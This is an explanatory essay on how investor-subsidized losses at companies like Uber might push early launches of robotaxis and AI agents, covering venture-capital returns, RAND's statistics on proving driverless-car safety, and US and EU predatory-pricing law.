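# Investor-subsidized losses and the early launch of autonomous AI systems

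## What are investor-subsidized losses, and when is an autonomous system launched too early?

A company makes an investor-subsidized loss when it charges customers less than its costs and covers the gap with investors' money. Uber and other ride-hailing companies made the practice familiar in the 2010s. It matters for safety because some companies that depend on investors' money also build autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that act without a person approving each step. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with or without a human monitor in the car. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. Either one can take over paid work, and so might turn a loss into a profit. A company that badly needs the profit may launch the system before it works well enough.

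### One taxi ride

Suppose a trip across town costs $20 to provide, with $16 going to the driver and $4 to the app, insurance, customer support and head office. In 2015 Uber's passengers paid only 41% of what their trips cost, according to an analysis by the transport consultant Hubert Horan that appeared in Fortune's *Investors Are Questioning the True Value of an Uber Ride* (2017). At that rate the passenger pays $8.20, which covers only about half of the driver's pay. The driver would find other work if paid less than $16, so investors put in the missing $11.80.

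Without the subsidy, the passenger pays the full $20. Uber says its US take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, is now around 20%. On this trip, the company would keep $4 and the driver would get $16.

Some of these subsidies are sensible. A ride-hailing service with few drivers has long waits, so passengers give up on it, and then the drivers leave too. Investors told Fortune that a service therefore needs subsidies in a new city, because discounts and bonuses bring in passengers and drivers together. If this works, the service improves as more people join, and the company can raise fares toward cost without losing all its passengers.

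Other subsidies continue year after year. In June 2017 Uber was still offering some passengers in San Francisco, its home city and most mature market, half off their next ten rides. In India a price war with a local rival, Ola, pushed fares as low as 8 cents per kilometer. A discount that a rival can match gives no lasting advantage, and it makes it hard to tell how many customers would stay at the full price. "How do you know where the bottom is?" asked Bejul Somaia, a partner at an investment firm with no stake in Uber. If the loss per trip in a company's oldest cities has not shrunk after several years, the subsidy is no longer helping the business get started.

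Investors also cover losses from research spending, but these differ from losses on sales below cost. A developer that pays engineers and test drivers for five years before it carries a single passenger sells nothing below cost, and its losses do not grow with each sale. Because the accounts combine research spending and losses on cheap rides in one total, a headline about billions lost is not enough by itself to show that a company underprices its product. The distinction is of limited use for questions about safety, because investors who paid for research want their money back as much as investors who paid for cheap rides. Still, a company's hurry to repay its research costs is evidence about investor pressure in general, not about below-cost selling.

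### Runway, exit and the search for a few huge successes

A company's runway is how long it can operate before its cash runs out at its current rate of loss. With $600 million in the bank and a loss of $50 million a month, the runway is twelve months. The company can lengthen it by raising prices, cutting costs or persuading investors to put in more money, which is harder if nothing has improved since they last invested.

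Much of the money for young companies comes from venture capital funds. A fund collects money from large institutions, buys shares in startups and aims to sell the shares for more later. This sale, called an exit, can be a stock-market listing, a takeover or a private sale. Investors can exit even if the company never makes a profit. Wansley and Weinstein point out in *Venture Predation* that early investors can do well even if the company never earns back its past losses, as long as they find buyers who believe it might. Earning back past losses is called recoupment, though US antitrust law gives that word a narrower meaning.

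Most venture investments lose money. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for the investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of the gross returns. Investors could not reliably pick these companies in advance. At one large and successful firm, the scores partners gave companies at the first investment had a correlation of 0.1 with the eventual returns.

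Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies. If six fail and three return roughly what they cost, the fund recovers about $30 million of its $100 million. It would still lose about $50 million overall if the tenth company doubled in value, but would gain about $30 million if that company grew tenfold.

Venture investors pay in stages because they cannot tell in advance which startups will succeed. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Investors might first be able to buy a test that has a one-in-ten chance of showing that the project's chance of success is really 10%. After that good news, the project is worth $890 on average, net of its cost, so the test is worth buying at any price below $89. Paying in stages is a good way to fund uncertain ideas, but it also gives a startup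 only a short time before its money runs out, so the startup needs good news to show at regular intervals. Under milestone funding, investors promise money in advance but pay it only when the company reaches a stated goal. If that goal is a launch, the company doesn't receive the money until it launches.

Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture funds push founders to take bigger risks than the founders would choose. A fund can spread its bets, whereas a founder has most of a career and a fortune tied up in one company. Venture investors also usually hold shares that entitle them to get their money back first, so the founder gets little from a mediocre sale of the company and a great deal from a spectacular one. One resulting strategy is "blitzscaling", a term from the investor Reid Hoffman, who advises startups in a race to put growth ahead of efficiency,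 launch products that embarrass them and leave some problems unsolved. An embarrassing first version of a photo-sharing app loses the company some users, but a robotaxi launched in that state can also harm people in the street. Broughman and Wansley make the general point that people outside the bargain between founder and investor bear risk without being paid for it.

The evidence for skewed returns is strong. Broughman and Wansley partly inferred the pressure on founders, because they could not sit in on private meetings and relied on public statements, court cases and patterns that many startups share. They also have to guess what a startup would have done with more cautious investors.

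### The claim in five links

The claim that investor-subsidized losses lead to early launches is a chain, and each link has to hold:

1. The company sells below cost.
2. Its investors need a route to profit or exit.
3. Replacing paid people or human supervision is a main route.
4. This need changes when, or how widely, the company launches the system.
5. The launch comes before the system is reliable.

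Human supervision here means people who watch an autonomous system and can step in, on the spot or remotely. A launch can be the first public use of a system, a widening of that use or the removal of supervision. Removing supervision deserves the most attention because it brings the largest financial reward and also removes the last person able to catch an error. In the example of the $20 trip, the driver accounts for $16 of the cost. A robotaxi with a paid monitor behind the wheel saves none of that $16, and the company also has to pay for sensors and engineers. It saves the money only once it removes the monitor. Similarly, a customer using an AI agent to write code saves far less while a programmer still has to check every step. This incentive makes the claim worth taking seriously, but it is not yet evidence that any company has acted on it.

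Investor-subsidized losses do not always lead a company to launch an autonomous system too early. The company's owner may tolerate years of losses. The company may end its losses by raising fares instead of automating. It may want automation urgently but be unable to launch sooner because the engineering is not ready or a regulator refuses a permit. Or it may hurry to launch a system that turns out to work.

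The link between financial need and the launch decision is the hard one to establish, because it depends on whether a company with the same technology, rivals and managers, but no losses to recover, would have acted differently. A profitable company that fears a competitor may launch just as early. So may a founder who wants the glory of being first, or a badly run company in which nobody has the job of stopping a launch, and all of these cases look the same from outside.

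Evidence that can help separate them includes launch plans that moved when the runway shortened, a funding contract that paid out on a launch, or different behavior by two companies with similar cars and different owners. Internal messages about money would help too, although people mention money in most business decisions. Competition is the hardest alternative to separate from financial pressure, since investors often fund a company's effort to beat its rivals. A fund that tells a founder to beat a rival is applying both kinds of pressure, and it may be impossible to tell which one moved the launch date.

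A launch is premature, or "before the system is reliable," if it fails any one of three tests. The same launch can pass some of these tests and fail others.

### The harm test

The harm test is whether the system is worse than what it replaces, which for a robotaxi is usually human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, puts the American figures for 2013 at 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

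The comparison is complicated because the human figure depends on which vehicles, years and crashes are counted. It includes motorcycles, which have about 20 times the overall death rate per mile. It also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Many crashes go unreported, and adding an estimate of them doubles the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi company logs every scraped bumper, its cars can look worse than human drivers even when they are better.

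Averages can also hide risks to particular groups or in particular situations. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists possible "hot spots" of risk for computer drivers: harm that falls mostly on pedestrians, children or construction workers; crashes that result from breaking traffic laws; and specific failures such as driving into flood water or getting in the way at an emergency scene. A fleet could be safer than human drivers overall because it avoids drunk-driving crashes, yet still be more dangerous to road crews. Whether it passes the harm test then depends on whether the test considers total harm or harm to each group, so a fair use of the test reports both.

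A company can pass the harm test. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2026) cites data published by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, that show 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. But such data exist only after a great deal of driving, so nobody knows the test's result on launch day, and a reckless company can pass it by luck.

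### The evidence test

The evidence test is whether the data the company had when it decided to launch could have shown that the system was safe, regardless of what happened afterward. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it takes to show this.

Let F be the chance of a failure, say a death, in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)^n. Suppose that a car as dangerous as a human driver would get through n miles without a death only 5% of the time. Then a clean record over n miles is good evidence, at 95% confidence, that the car is no more dangerous than that. To find n, set (1 − F)^n equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence, and take logarithms. Since F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the result is:

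failure-free miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

At 95% confidence, the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3. The human death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5% of that distance.

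The required distance is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so it takes fewer miles to learn about more common events. Reported injuries are about 71 times as common as deaths, so they require about 1/71 of the distance, or 3.9 million miles. Reported crashes require 1.6 million miles, which the same 100 cars could drive in a month.

These are the easiest versions of the question because they assume a perfect record. If there is a single death, the distance required under the more general formula is about 435 million miles. "No worse than a human" is also a weaker claim than "better than a human". To show that a fleet is 20% safer, an observer has to distinguish a rate of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from a rate of 1.09, which means waiting for about a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock's results for the three kinds of event follow, with the time for 100 cars in brackets.

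| What the driving has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given a perfect record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

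Using more cars would speed this up. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test." The arithmetic is correct, but the policy is uncomfortable because proof about deaths would arrive only after the launch it was supposed to justify. The policy also gives every company a respectable reason to launch early, whatever its real motive.

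If the evidence test required 275 million miles without a death before any launch, every robotaxi launch would fail it, so it couldn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The evidence required should instead grow with the size of the launch. If a company's robotaxis were ten times as deadly as human drivers without anyone knowing it, they would cause an average of about 0.11 deaths in a pilot of one million miles, and about 11 over 100 million miles across several cities. The company can reasonably start the pilot with almost no direct evidence about deaths if it has good evidence about crashes and injuries, which takes only a few million miles with monitors on board to collect, but it needs more evidence before expanding to several cities. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies as a middle step, along with simulation, tests of difficult scenarios and rules that regulators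 revise as they learn.

A low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, since a car may handle parking lots very well but handle rare, deadly high-speed situations poorly. The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same for all n miles, but developers constantly change their software. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version provide little evidence about a new one, so relying on them requires an argument that the change did not increase the failure rate.

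### The waiting test

The waiting test is whether a later launch would have meant less total harm, counting the people ordinary drivers kill in the meantime. The best-known analysis favors launching early. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compares a policy that allows self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that hold them back until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored. At best, the number of deaths was about the same, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

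*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind this. The user enters assumptions about how fast travel grows, how safe ordinary cars become, when self-driving cars arrive, how fast they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether old ones can be upgraded. The model then calculates the deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars.

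RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. The early cars save more lives because they have twenty more years on the road and because they improve by driving, with a large fleet encountering more situations sooner.

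The model supports a narrower conclusion than its reputation suggests. Every early launch in the comparison involves a car that is already 10% safer than a human driver and that the regulator knows to be safer, so the car has passed the harm test and the evidence test before the waiting test begins. RAND concedes that there is no accepted method for establishing this. The model doesn't justify launching a car that is worse than human drivers, or one whose safety nobody has measured. The speed at which the cars spread and improve is also an input, so a user who doubts that an early launch speeds up learning can enter a different number and will get a smaller benefit.

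The length of the delay also matters. The scenarios above differ by twenty years and cover the whole US car market. A company deciding whether to keep its monitors for another six months has far fewer lives at stake. Suppose its fleet would drive 10 million miles in that time. Human drivers would cause about 0.11 deaths over that distance, and cars that are 10% safer would avoid about 0.01 of a death. If the cars turn out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would add 0.11 deaths. The direct saving in lives over such a short delay is close to nothing, so the case for hurrying depends on what the company learns by launching early and how much sooner the technology spreads.

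Public backlash could reverse that effect. Kalra raised this herself: a single crash by a fairly safe car might "grind the industry to a halt", with the greatest loss of life over time as the result, and she thought the right moment probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Later surveys suggest that the worry was sound. One that the Progressive Policy Institute cites found that 13% of US drivers would trust a ride in a self-driving vehicle and 61% would be afraid, and this in a country where Waymo's cars were already doing so well. A company that launches too early therefore puts its competitors' launches at risk along with its own. (Kalra had a family connection to the industry, which RAND disclosed: her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle startup. RAND states that he and his employers had no influence on the work.)

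A count of lives also leaves out who takes the risk. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the cyclist in the next lane hasn't chosen to take it. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays a comparison with medicine, where nobody would skip the trial of a new cancer drug because patients will die of cancer while it runs. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The comparison is a stronger objection to some launches than to others. A small pilot with monitors is itself a kind of trial, although the other people on the road never consented to it. Removing the monitors from a whole city's fleet on thin evidence is closer to skipping the trial.

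RAND argues that early launch helps because small fleets with safety drivers collect miles slowly. The objection most relevant to investors' money is that a company can learn most of the same things with safety drivers still in the cars, since those cars meet the same streets and weather. Kalra and Paddock note that when a driver takes over, engineers can reconstruct what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. Some information is lost, because the reconstruction is a simulation and may be wrong, and because a company that never runs empty cars cannot find out how they cope when they get stuck. But wages are the main thing keeping a supervised fleet small. A company with enough funding can pay thousands of safety drivers and learn nearly as fast as it would with an unsupervised fleet. If it cannot afford them, it will be hard to tell whether it is launching in order to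 learn or because it is running out of money.

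## What does antitrust law say about recovering losses from low prices?

Antitrust law deals more directly than any other body of law with companies that sell below cost and hope to earn the money back. Predatory pricing means pricing below cost to drive out or discipline rivals, with the aim of charging more afterwards. It is illegal in the United States, but rivals who sue over it rarely win, mainly because they have to prove that the company was likely to recoup its losses. Recoupment has a narrow legal meaning, so a court can find it unlikely even when a company has a good plan for repaying its investors.

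### The two-part test

The test that American courts apply comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). A plaintiff must prove two things:

1. The defendant's prices were below "an appropriate measure" of its costs.
2. The defendant had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses or, in a case under section 2 of the Sherman Act, a dangerous probability of doing so.

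Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolizing a market or attempting to. The looser wording "reasonable prospect" applies to claims under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which forbids charging buyers different prices where this may injure competition.

Under either statute, recoupment means raising prices above the competitive level and keeping them there long enough to repay the losses with interest. The Court requires it because customers gain from low prices, and they keep that gain if the company can never raise prices above the competitive level. In the Court's words, "unsuccessful predation is in general a boon to consumers."

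The Court has never settled which costs count. The most influential answer comes from a 1975 article by the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner. As Wansley and Weinstein recount, they proposed that courts treat a price as unlawful if it is below average variable cost and as lawful otherwise. Variable costs are those that rise with each extra sale. In the earlier example of a $20 taxi trip, the driver's $16 is a variable cost. Suppose that $1 of the remaining $4 also varies with each trip, and that the other $3 pays for head office and software. The average variable cost is then $17. A fare of $18 is $2 below the full cost but lawful under this test, because the company has to pay the $3 anyway and is $1 better off for running the trip. The subsidized fare of $8.20 is unlawful under the test, because each extra trip adds $8.80 to the company's loss.

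Many courts later softened this rule. They presumed that a price between average variable cost and average total cost (here, between $17 and $20) was lawful, but let the plaintiff rebut the presumption with evidence about intent and the market. Plaintiffs had won as many as 78% of reported predatory pricing cases before the Areeda-Turner article. They won 8% in the seven years after it and 17% under the softer version. In the first six years after *Brooke Group*, they won none in federal court. These figures exclude settlements, some of which have been large.

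### Televisions and cigarettes

The emphasis on recoupment goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Two American companies, Zenith and National Union Electric, accused 21 Japanese manufacturers and Japanese-controlled firms of conspiring from as early as 1953. The defendants had allegedly kept television prices high in Japan and used the profits to sell at a loss in the United States, in order to drive American manufacturers out of the market. An expert in the case estimated the losses at up to 25% of sales. During the 1970s, the defendants' share of the American market rose from a fifth or less to nearly half, and the number of American manufacturers fell from 19 to 13.

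The Court sided with the defendants, by five votes to four, because it could not see how they would ever recover their losses. After two decades of alleged losses, Zenith and another American company, RCA, still had the two largest market shares, about 40% between them. Later gains would have to cover those losses with interest, which might take about another two decades. Throughout that time, the 21 companies would have to keep prices high together, although each could profit by undercutting the others, and they would have to keep new manufacturers out of the market. The Court took the alleged scheme's lack of success as strong evidence that there was no conspiracy. It called predatory pricing schemes "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful", though it did not rule that they are impossible. It also required plaintiffs with an implausible theory to bring stronger evidence than usual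 to get a trial.

*Brooke Group* went further, because the Court accepted much of the plaintiff's account. Liggett, a cigarette maker whose market share had fallen to just over 2%, began selling plain-packaged generic cigarettes in 1980 at about 30% below the price of branded ones. By 1984 generics had 4% of the market. Brown & Williamson was losing more than its share of customers to them, so it introduced its own generics and offered wholesalers bigger rebates than Liggett did. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was trying to force it to raise its generic prices, so that fewer smokers would switch from branded cigarettes. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million. The trial judge tripled the award, as the law provides, but then threw it out.

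The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the judge. A reasonable jury could have found that Brown & Williamson priced below cost for 18 months and meant to harm competition, but Liggett still lost because it had not shown that the company was likely to recoup its losses. Brown & Williamson had only 11–12% of the cigarette market. It bore the losses alone, while any later increase in profits would go to all six cigarette makers in proportion to their sales. To recover $1, it would have had to raise the whole industry's profits by about $9. Generic cigarettes also kept gaining share, reaching about 15% of the market by 1989.

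### How much a company has to earn back

Suppose a company loses $2 billion a year for three years and then has five years of higher prices in which to recoup. Its investors could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, so the early losses have to grow at that rate. If each loss falls at the end of its year, the total at the end of the third year, in billions, is:

2 × 1.1² + 2 × 1.1 + 2 = 2.42 + 2.20 + 2.00 = $6.62 billion

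Later profits are worth less for the same reason. An extra profit of P in each of the next five years is worth, at the end of the third year:

P/1.1 + P/1.1² + P/1.1³ + P/1.1⁴ + P/1.1⁵ = 3.79 × P

Setting the two equal gives P = 6.62 / 3.79, or about $1.75 billion a year. Without interest, the answer would be $1.2 billion.

This is extra profit, on top of what the company would earn at competitive prices. If it sells a billion trips a year and the competitive fare is $20, it has to charge $21.75 for five years without losing passengers. If the investors want 20% a year, the extra profit needed rises to about $2.4 billion. If the plan has an even chance of working and yields nothing when it fails, the company needs about $3.5 billion a year if it succeeds. Any newcomer who can offer the same ride for $20.50 ruins the plan, which is why courts pay so much attention to barriers to entry.

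### Would a rational company try it?

The economic case for doubting that predatory pricing makes sense owes most to John McGee, a Chicago economist who went through the trial record of the Standard Oil case in 1958. He concluded that the company had not systematically used price cuts to destroy its rivals and would have been foolish to try. A predator with three quarters of a market sells three times as much as its rivals combined, so at equal costs it loses about three times as much as they do. The rivals can close temporarily and return when prices go up. Buying them would bring in monopoly profits at once, without a price war. If prices rise, new companies will enter unless something keeps them out. McGee also objected that the usual account assumes the predator already has monopoly profits, so it cannot explain how the monopoly arose.

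In a 1971 study of federal cases, Roland Koller examined 26 that plaintiffs had won and that had an adequate trial record. He found real attempts at predation in seven, four of which succeeded. He conceded that a price war ending in a merger or in collusion is less likely to reach a court, and that predation may be rare because it is illegal. The law professor Christopher Leslie argued that McGee had drawn firm conclusions from ambiguous evidence in his history, and pointed to later research showing that Standard Oil did price below cost.

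A more basic reply to McGee is that his argument assumes companies know more than they do. If everyone knows everyone else's costs, a rival can see that a price is unsustainable and wait it out, or borrow money to survive. Patrick Bolton, Joseph Brodley and Michael Riordan argued in a 2000 article, which Wansley and Weinstein rely on heavily, that predation can be rational when companies and their lenders lack this information. Three of the mechanisms they describe matter for companies that depend on investors' money.

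A company that prices below cost can drive out rivals by convincing them that its costs are low. A rival that sees a $12 fare cannot tell whether the company has cut its costs to $12 or is losing $8 a trip. If the rival believes costs have fallen, the sensible decision is to leave the market. Wansley and Weinstein add that a startup can mislead rivals this way more easily when its backers are known for betting on new technology.

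A predator can use low prices to cut off a rival's funding. The low prices hurt the rival's results, and its investors may blame its managers and stop funding it. In Sacramento in the 1980s, a well-funded newcomer built a cable television network to compete with the local monopoly. The monopoly cut its prices drastically, the newcomer's backers stopped funding it, and the newcomer left the market. A startup with enough cash for only twelve months is easy to drive out this way, even if its costs are lower than the predator's.

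A company that fights a ruinous price war in one city may gain a reputation that keeps potential rivals out of other cities. Its losses are then in one market and its gains in others, so a recoupment calculation for the first city alone would leave out those gains.

McGee's point about buying rivals can also be answered, because a price war can make a rival willing to sell. *Competition Snuffed Out* (2024), a workshop transcript from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, includes a speaker's example of the online shoe shop Zappos. Zappos refused an offer from Amazon, Amazon then reportedly lost $150 million selling shoes below cost, and Zappos agreed to the takeover. Another speaker said that in the 1990s Northwest Airlines cut its Detroit–Philadelphia fare to $49, lost $10 million and drove out the small carrier Spirit. The fare later rose to $460.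 Both speakers came from groups that campaign against corporate concentration, and Amazon and the airlines were not there to respond.

The newer theory shows that predatory pricing can be profitable, which undermines the claim that it makes no sense. It does not show how often companies do it. Wansley and Weinstein admit that economists had trouble finding real companies that fit the models, and they offer venture-backed startups as the missing examples. McGee asked where a company without a monopoly would get the money for a price war, and venture capital is at least one source.

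### The European rule

European Union law does not require the second half of the American test, proof that the company had a realistic chance of recouping its losses. In *AKZO* (1991), a case about a chemical company's price cuts against a smaller rival, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In *Tetra Pak II* (1996), about drink cartons, the court declined to require proof of likely recoupment, reasoning that intervention should be possible before a competitor is eliminated. In *France Télécom* (2009), about cheap broadband, the court confirmed that proof of recoupment is not required, although evidence about it can help show the company's intent.

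The difference matters less for startups because the European rule applies only to companies that are already dominant, and a startup losing money to win a market usually isn't. A European plaintiff has to show how much power the company has now, rather than what will happen to prices later, as an American plaintiff must.

### Ride-hailing companies in court

Sidecar got further than any other rival with a claim of this kind against Uber. It launched in 2012, let people drive passengers in their own cars before Uber did, and once had 10–15% of the market in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Chicago. It closed in 2015 and sued three years later, alleging that Uber had priced below cost to drive it out of business and had flooded competitors with fake ride requests.

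In January 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *SC Innovations, Inc. v. Uber Techs., Inc.* (2020), dismissed Sidecar's antitrust claims but allowed it to refile them. The claims failed because Uber still had a competitor, Lyft. If Uber raised its fares, Lyft might take its passengers. If Lyft raised its fares too, the two would be an oligopoly, and under an earlier appeals court ruling the Sherman Act does not apply to a company whose power depends on its competitor's cooperation.

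Sidecar rewrote its complaint to argue that Lyft could not restrain Uber even if it wanted to, because a smaller service has longer waits and so struggles to expand. In May 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the antitrust claims go ahead in its second *SC Innovations, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* ruling. According to Law Street Media's *Court Rules that Uber Must Face Antitrust Suit*, the judge accepted that Uber might recoup its losses by raising fares without passing the whole increase on to drivers, by taking a higher commission from drivers, or both.

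At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Uber did any of this. Sidecar permanently dropped its claims in August 2021, before anyone had tested the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Appears to Settle Last Major Antitrust Challenge by a Rival* (2021) described this as an apparent settlement.

Flywheel Taxi, San Francisco's oldest cab company, did worse with a similar complaint about Uber's $25 billion "venture capital war chest". Bloomberg Law's *Uber Dodges Another Antitrust Suit Claiming Predatory Pricing* (2020) reported that a different judge in the same federal court dismissed Flywheel's claims in March 2020. The judge threw out most of the revised version in November 2021. The judge's main objection was that Flywheel had not explained why Lyft couldn't keep Uber's prices down. The parties settled the remaining claims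 a few weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Resolves San Francisco Cab Company’s Predatory Pricing Suit* (2021).

India's Supreme Court was much readier to draw conclusions from losses. Meru, a taxi company, had complained about Uber's prices in the Delhi region, where Uber was allegedly losing 204 rupees on each trip. In September 2019 the court refused to stop an investigation, reasoning that such losses made no economic sense unless Uber intended to eliminate competition. The ruling only let the investigation proceed, and the court reached that conclusion too quickly, because a new service may also need subsidies to get started. Its reasoning is nearly the opposite of that in *Matsushita*, where the American court doubted that there was a scheme because the losses made no sense.

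### Higher fares and lower costs

The company that needs an extra $1.75 a trip could charge $21.75 for a ride with a competitive price of $20. It could also leave the fare at $20 and cut its cost per ride to $18.25 by replacing drivers with software. Its investors get the same money either way, but only the higher fare is recoupment in the legal sense. *Brooke Group* treats a low price that reflects low costs as "competition on the merits", which antitrust law exists to encourage.

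The Sidecar ruling makes the line between recoupment and efficiency look stranger. A court may count it as recoupment if Uber uses its market power to take another $1.75 out of each driver's pay, but the money Uber would save by no longer using drivers normally counts as efficiency.

Automation could make an unlawful price lawful by lowering the variable cost of a trip. A $10 fare is below the $17 average variable cost of a trip with a driver. If a driverless trip has variable costs of $6, the same fare passes the Areeda-Turner test, which excludes fixed costs such as the years of engineering needed to develop the system. The company would still be answerable for the period when it charged $10 and paid a driver.

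It makes sense to treat lower costs as a benefit, since competitors can copy the saving and fares then fall for everyone. But a price-cost test counts the risk that a cyclist will be hit by a car that should still have had a safety monitor in it only through the company's insurance and damages. Antitrust law leaves safety to regulators and injury claims. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Brooke Group*, the antitrust laws do not provide a remedy for every wrong a business commits.

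So a finding that recoupment is unlikely is weak evidence about whether a company is under pressure to automate. Such a finding usually means that competitors could expand, or new ones could enter, if the company raised its fares. This gives the company more reason to cut costs if it intends to stay in business and repay its investors, but it might instead shrink or close, or its owners might tolerate the losses. A finding that recoupment is likely wouldn't show whether the company is under pressure either, because a monopolist also keeps the savings from automation, though it can wait longer for them.

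A judge deciding whether Uber could raise fares in San Francisco does not need to decide why the company pursued driverless cars. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called autonomous vehicles "existential" for Uber. Wansley and Weinstein think he knew the existing business was unprofitable and wanted to eliminate the cost of drivers. Kalanick later pointed to competition instead, explaining that Uber had to innovate or risk competitors making it obsolete. A trial might still have helped show the reason, because a plaintiff can demand internal documents about costs, expected prices and plans for becoming profitable. But the cases settled, so no trial examined those documents.

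### Proposals to drop the recoupment requirement

Wansley and Weinstein would abolish the recoupment requirement. They argue that it fails to deter the early investors who fund a price war, because those investors can profit even if the company never recoups its losses. Others object on more general grounds. Leslie points out that customers who pay monopoly prices are worse off even if the company never recovers all its losses, and that a company may recover losses on one product through the price of another. The law professors Scott Hemphill and Philip Weiser argue that a price below cost is already evidence that the company expected to recoup.

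Wansley and Weinstein see no realistic chance that the Supreme Court will overrule *Brooke Group*, so they also suggest a milder approach. A plaintiff could satisfy the second half of the test by proving that investors expected the price war to remove or discipline rivals and believed the company had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. A jury could infer this from the investors' willingness to fund losses for years.

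The main objection is that a company sued for predation has cut its prices, which companies also do when they compete hard. In *Matsushita* the U.S. Supreme Court worried that mistaken findings of predation would "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect". The danger is greatest for new products. Wansley and Weinstein accept that a startup may have honest reasons to sell below cost, such as testing demand or attracting the first drivers and passengers, and they want liability only for low prices that are sustained and lead to market power. They admit that this line is hard to draw. A startup setting a launch discount would have to guess where a jury might draw it years later.

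California has a version of the stricter rule. Its Unfair Practices Act forbids selling below cost to injure competitors, and a state appeals court held in 2010, in a case between two San Francisco newspapers, that the plaintiff need not prove recoupment. The federal judge still dismissed Sidecar's claim under the act permanently, because the act exempts services whose rates the state's utilities commission has the power to set. The exemption applied even though the commission had never set Uber's rates.

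In 2020, the Democratic majority staff of a House antitrust panel recommended that Congress remove the recoupment requirement. At the FTC workshop in December 2024, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, criticized the *Brooke Group* test as out of touch with how companies behave, and mentioned startups competing with giants that can cover their losses with investors' money. Her remarks don't bind any court, and she left the agency soon afterwards, when the administration changed.

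If courts adopted the investor-belief test, automation plans could become a defense. Wansley and Weinstein would infer a belief in recoupment from facts suggesting that investors had no other realistic way to make a return. A company with a driverless program could argue that its investors expected to profit from the lower cost of providing rides, without higher fares. This defense would be stronger the more seriously the company pursued the program and the sooner it expected to launch.

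## How did ride-hailing companies and their investors get their money back?

Uber's earliest investors made hundreds of times their money by selling shares while the company was still losing billions of dollars. Uber first reported an operating profit, which excludes interest, tax and gains or losses on investments, in 2023. By then it had raised its fares, built a large delivery business and sold its driverless-car unit.

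Investors and companies recover their money separately. An investor who plans to sell needs other investors to believe in future profits by the time of the sale, while the company needs actual profits to survive without new money. A driverless-car program can help with a sale years before it carries a paying passenger, because buyers may pay for the profits they expect from it.

### Selling before the profits arrive

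Wansley and Weinstein call the investors' strategy "venture predation" and describe it in three steps:

1. Venture capital funds give a startup a very large amount of cash.
2. The startup uses the cash to price below cost, drive out rivals and take most of the market.
3. The funds, and often the founders, sell their shares to investors who believe that the company can earn back its losses.

The third step replaces the long period of high prices that a traditional predator needs. Many investors buy shares in loss-making companies. More than three quarters of the companies that listed on the stock market in 2017 had made a net loss in the previous twelve months.

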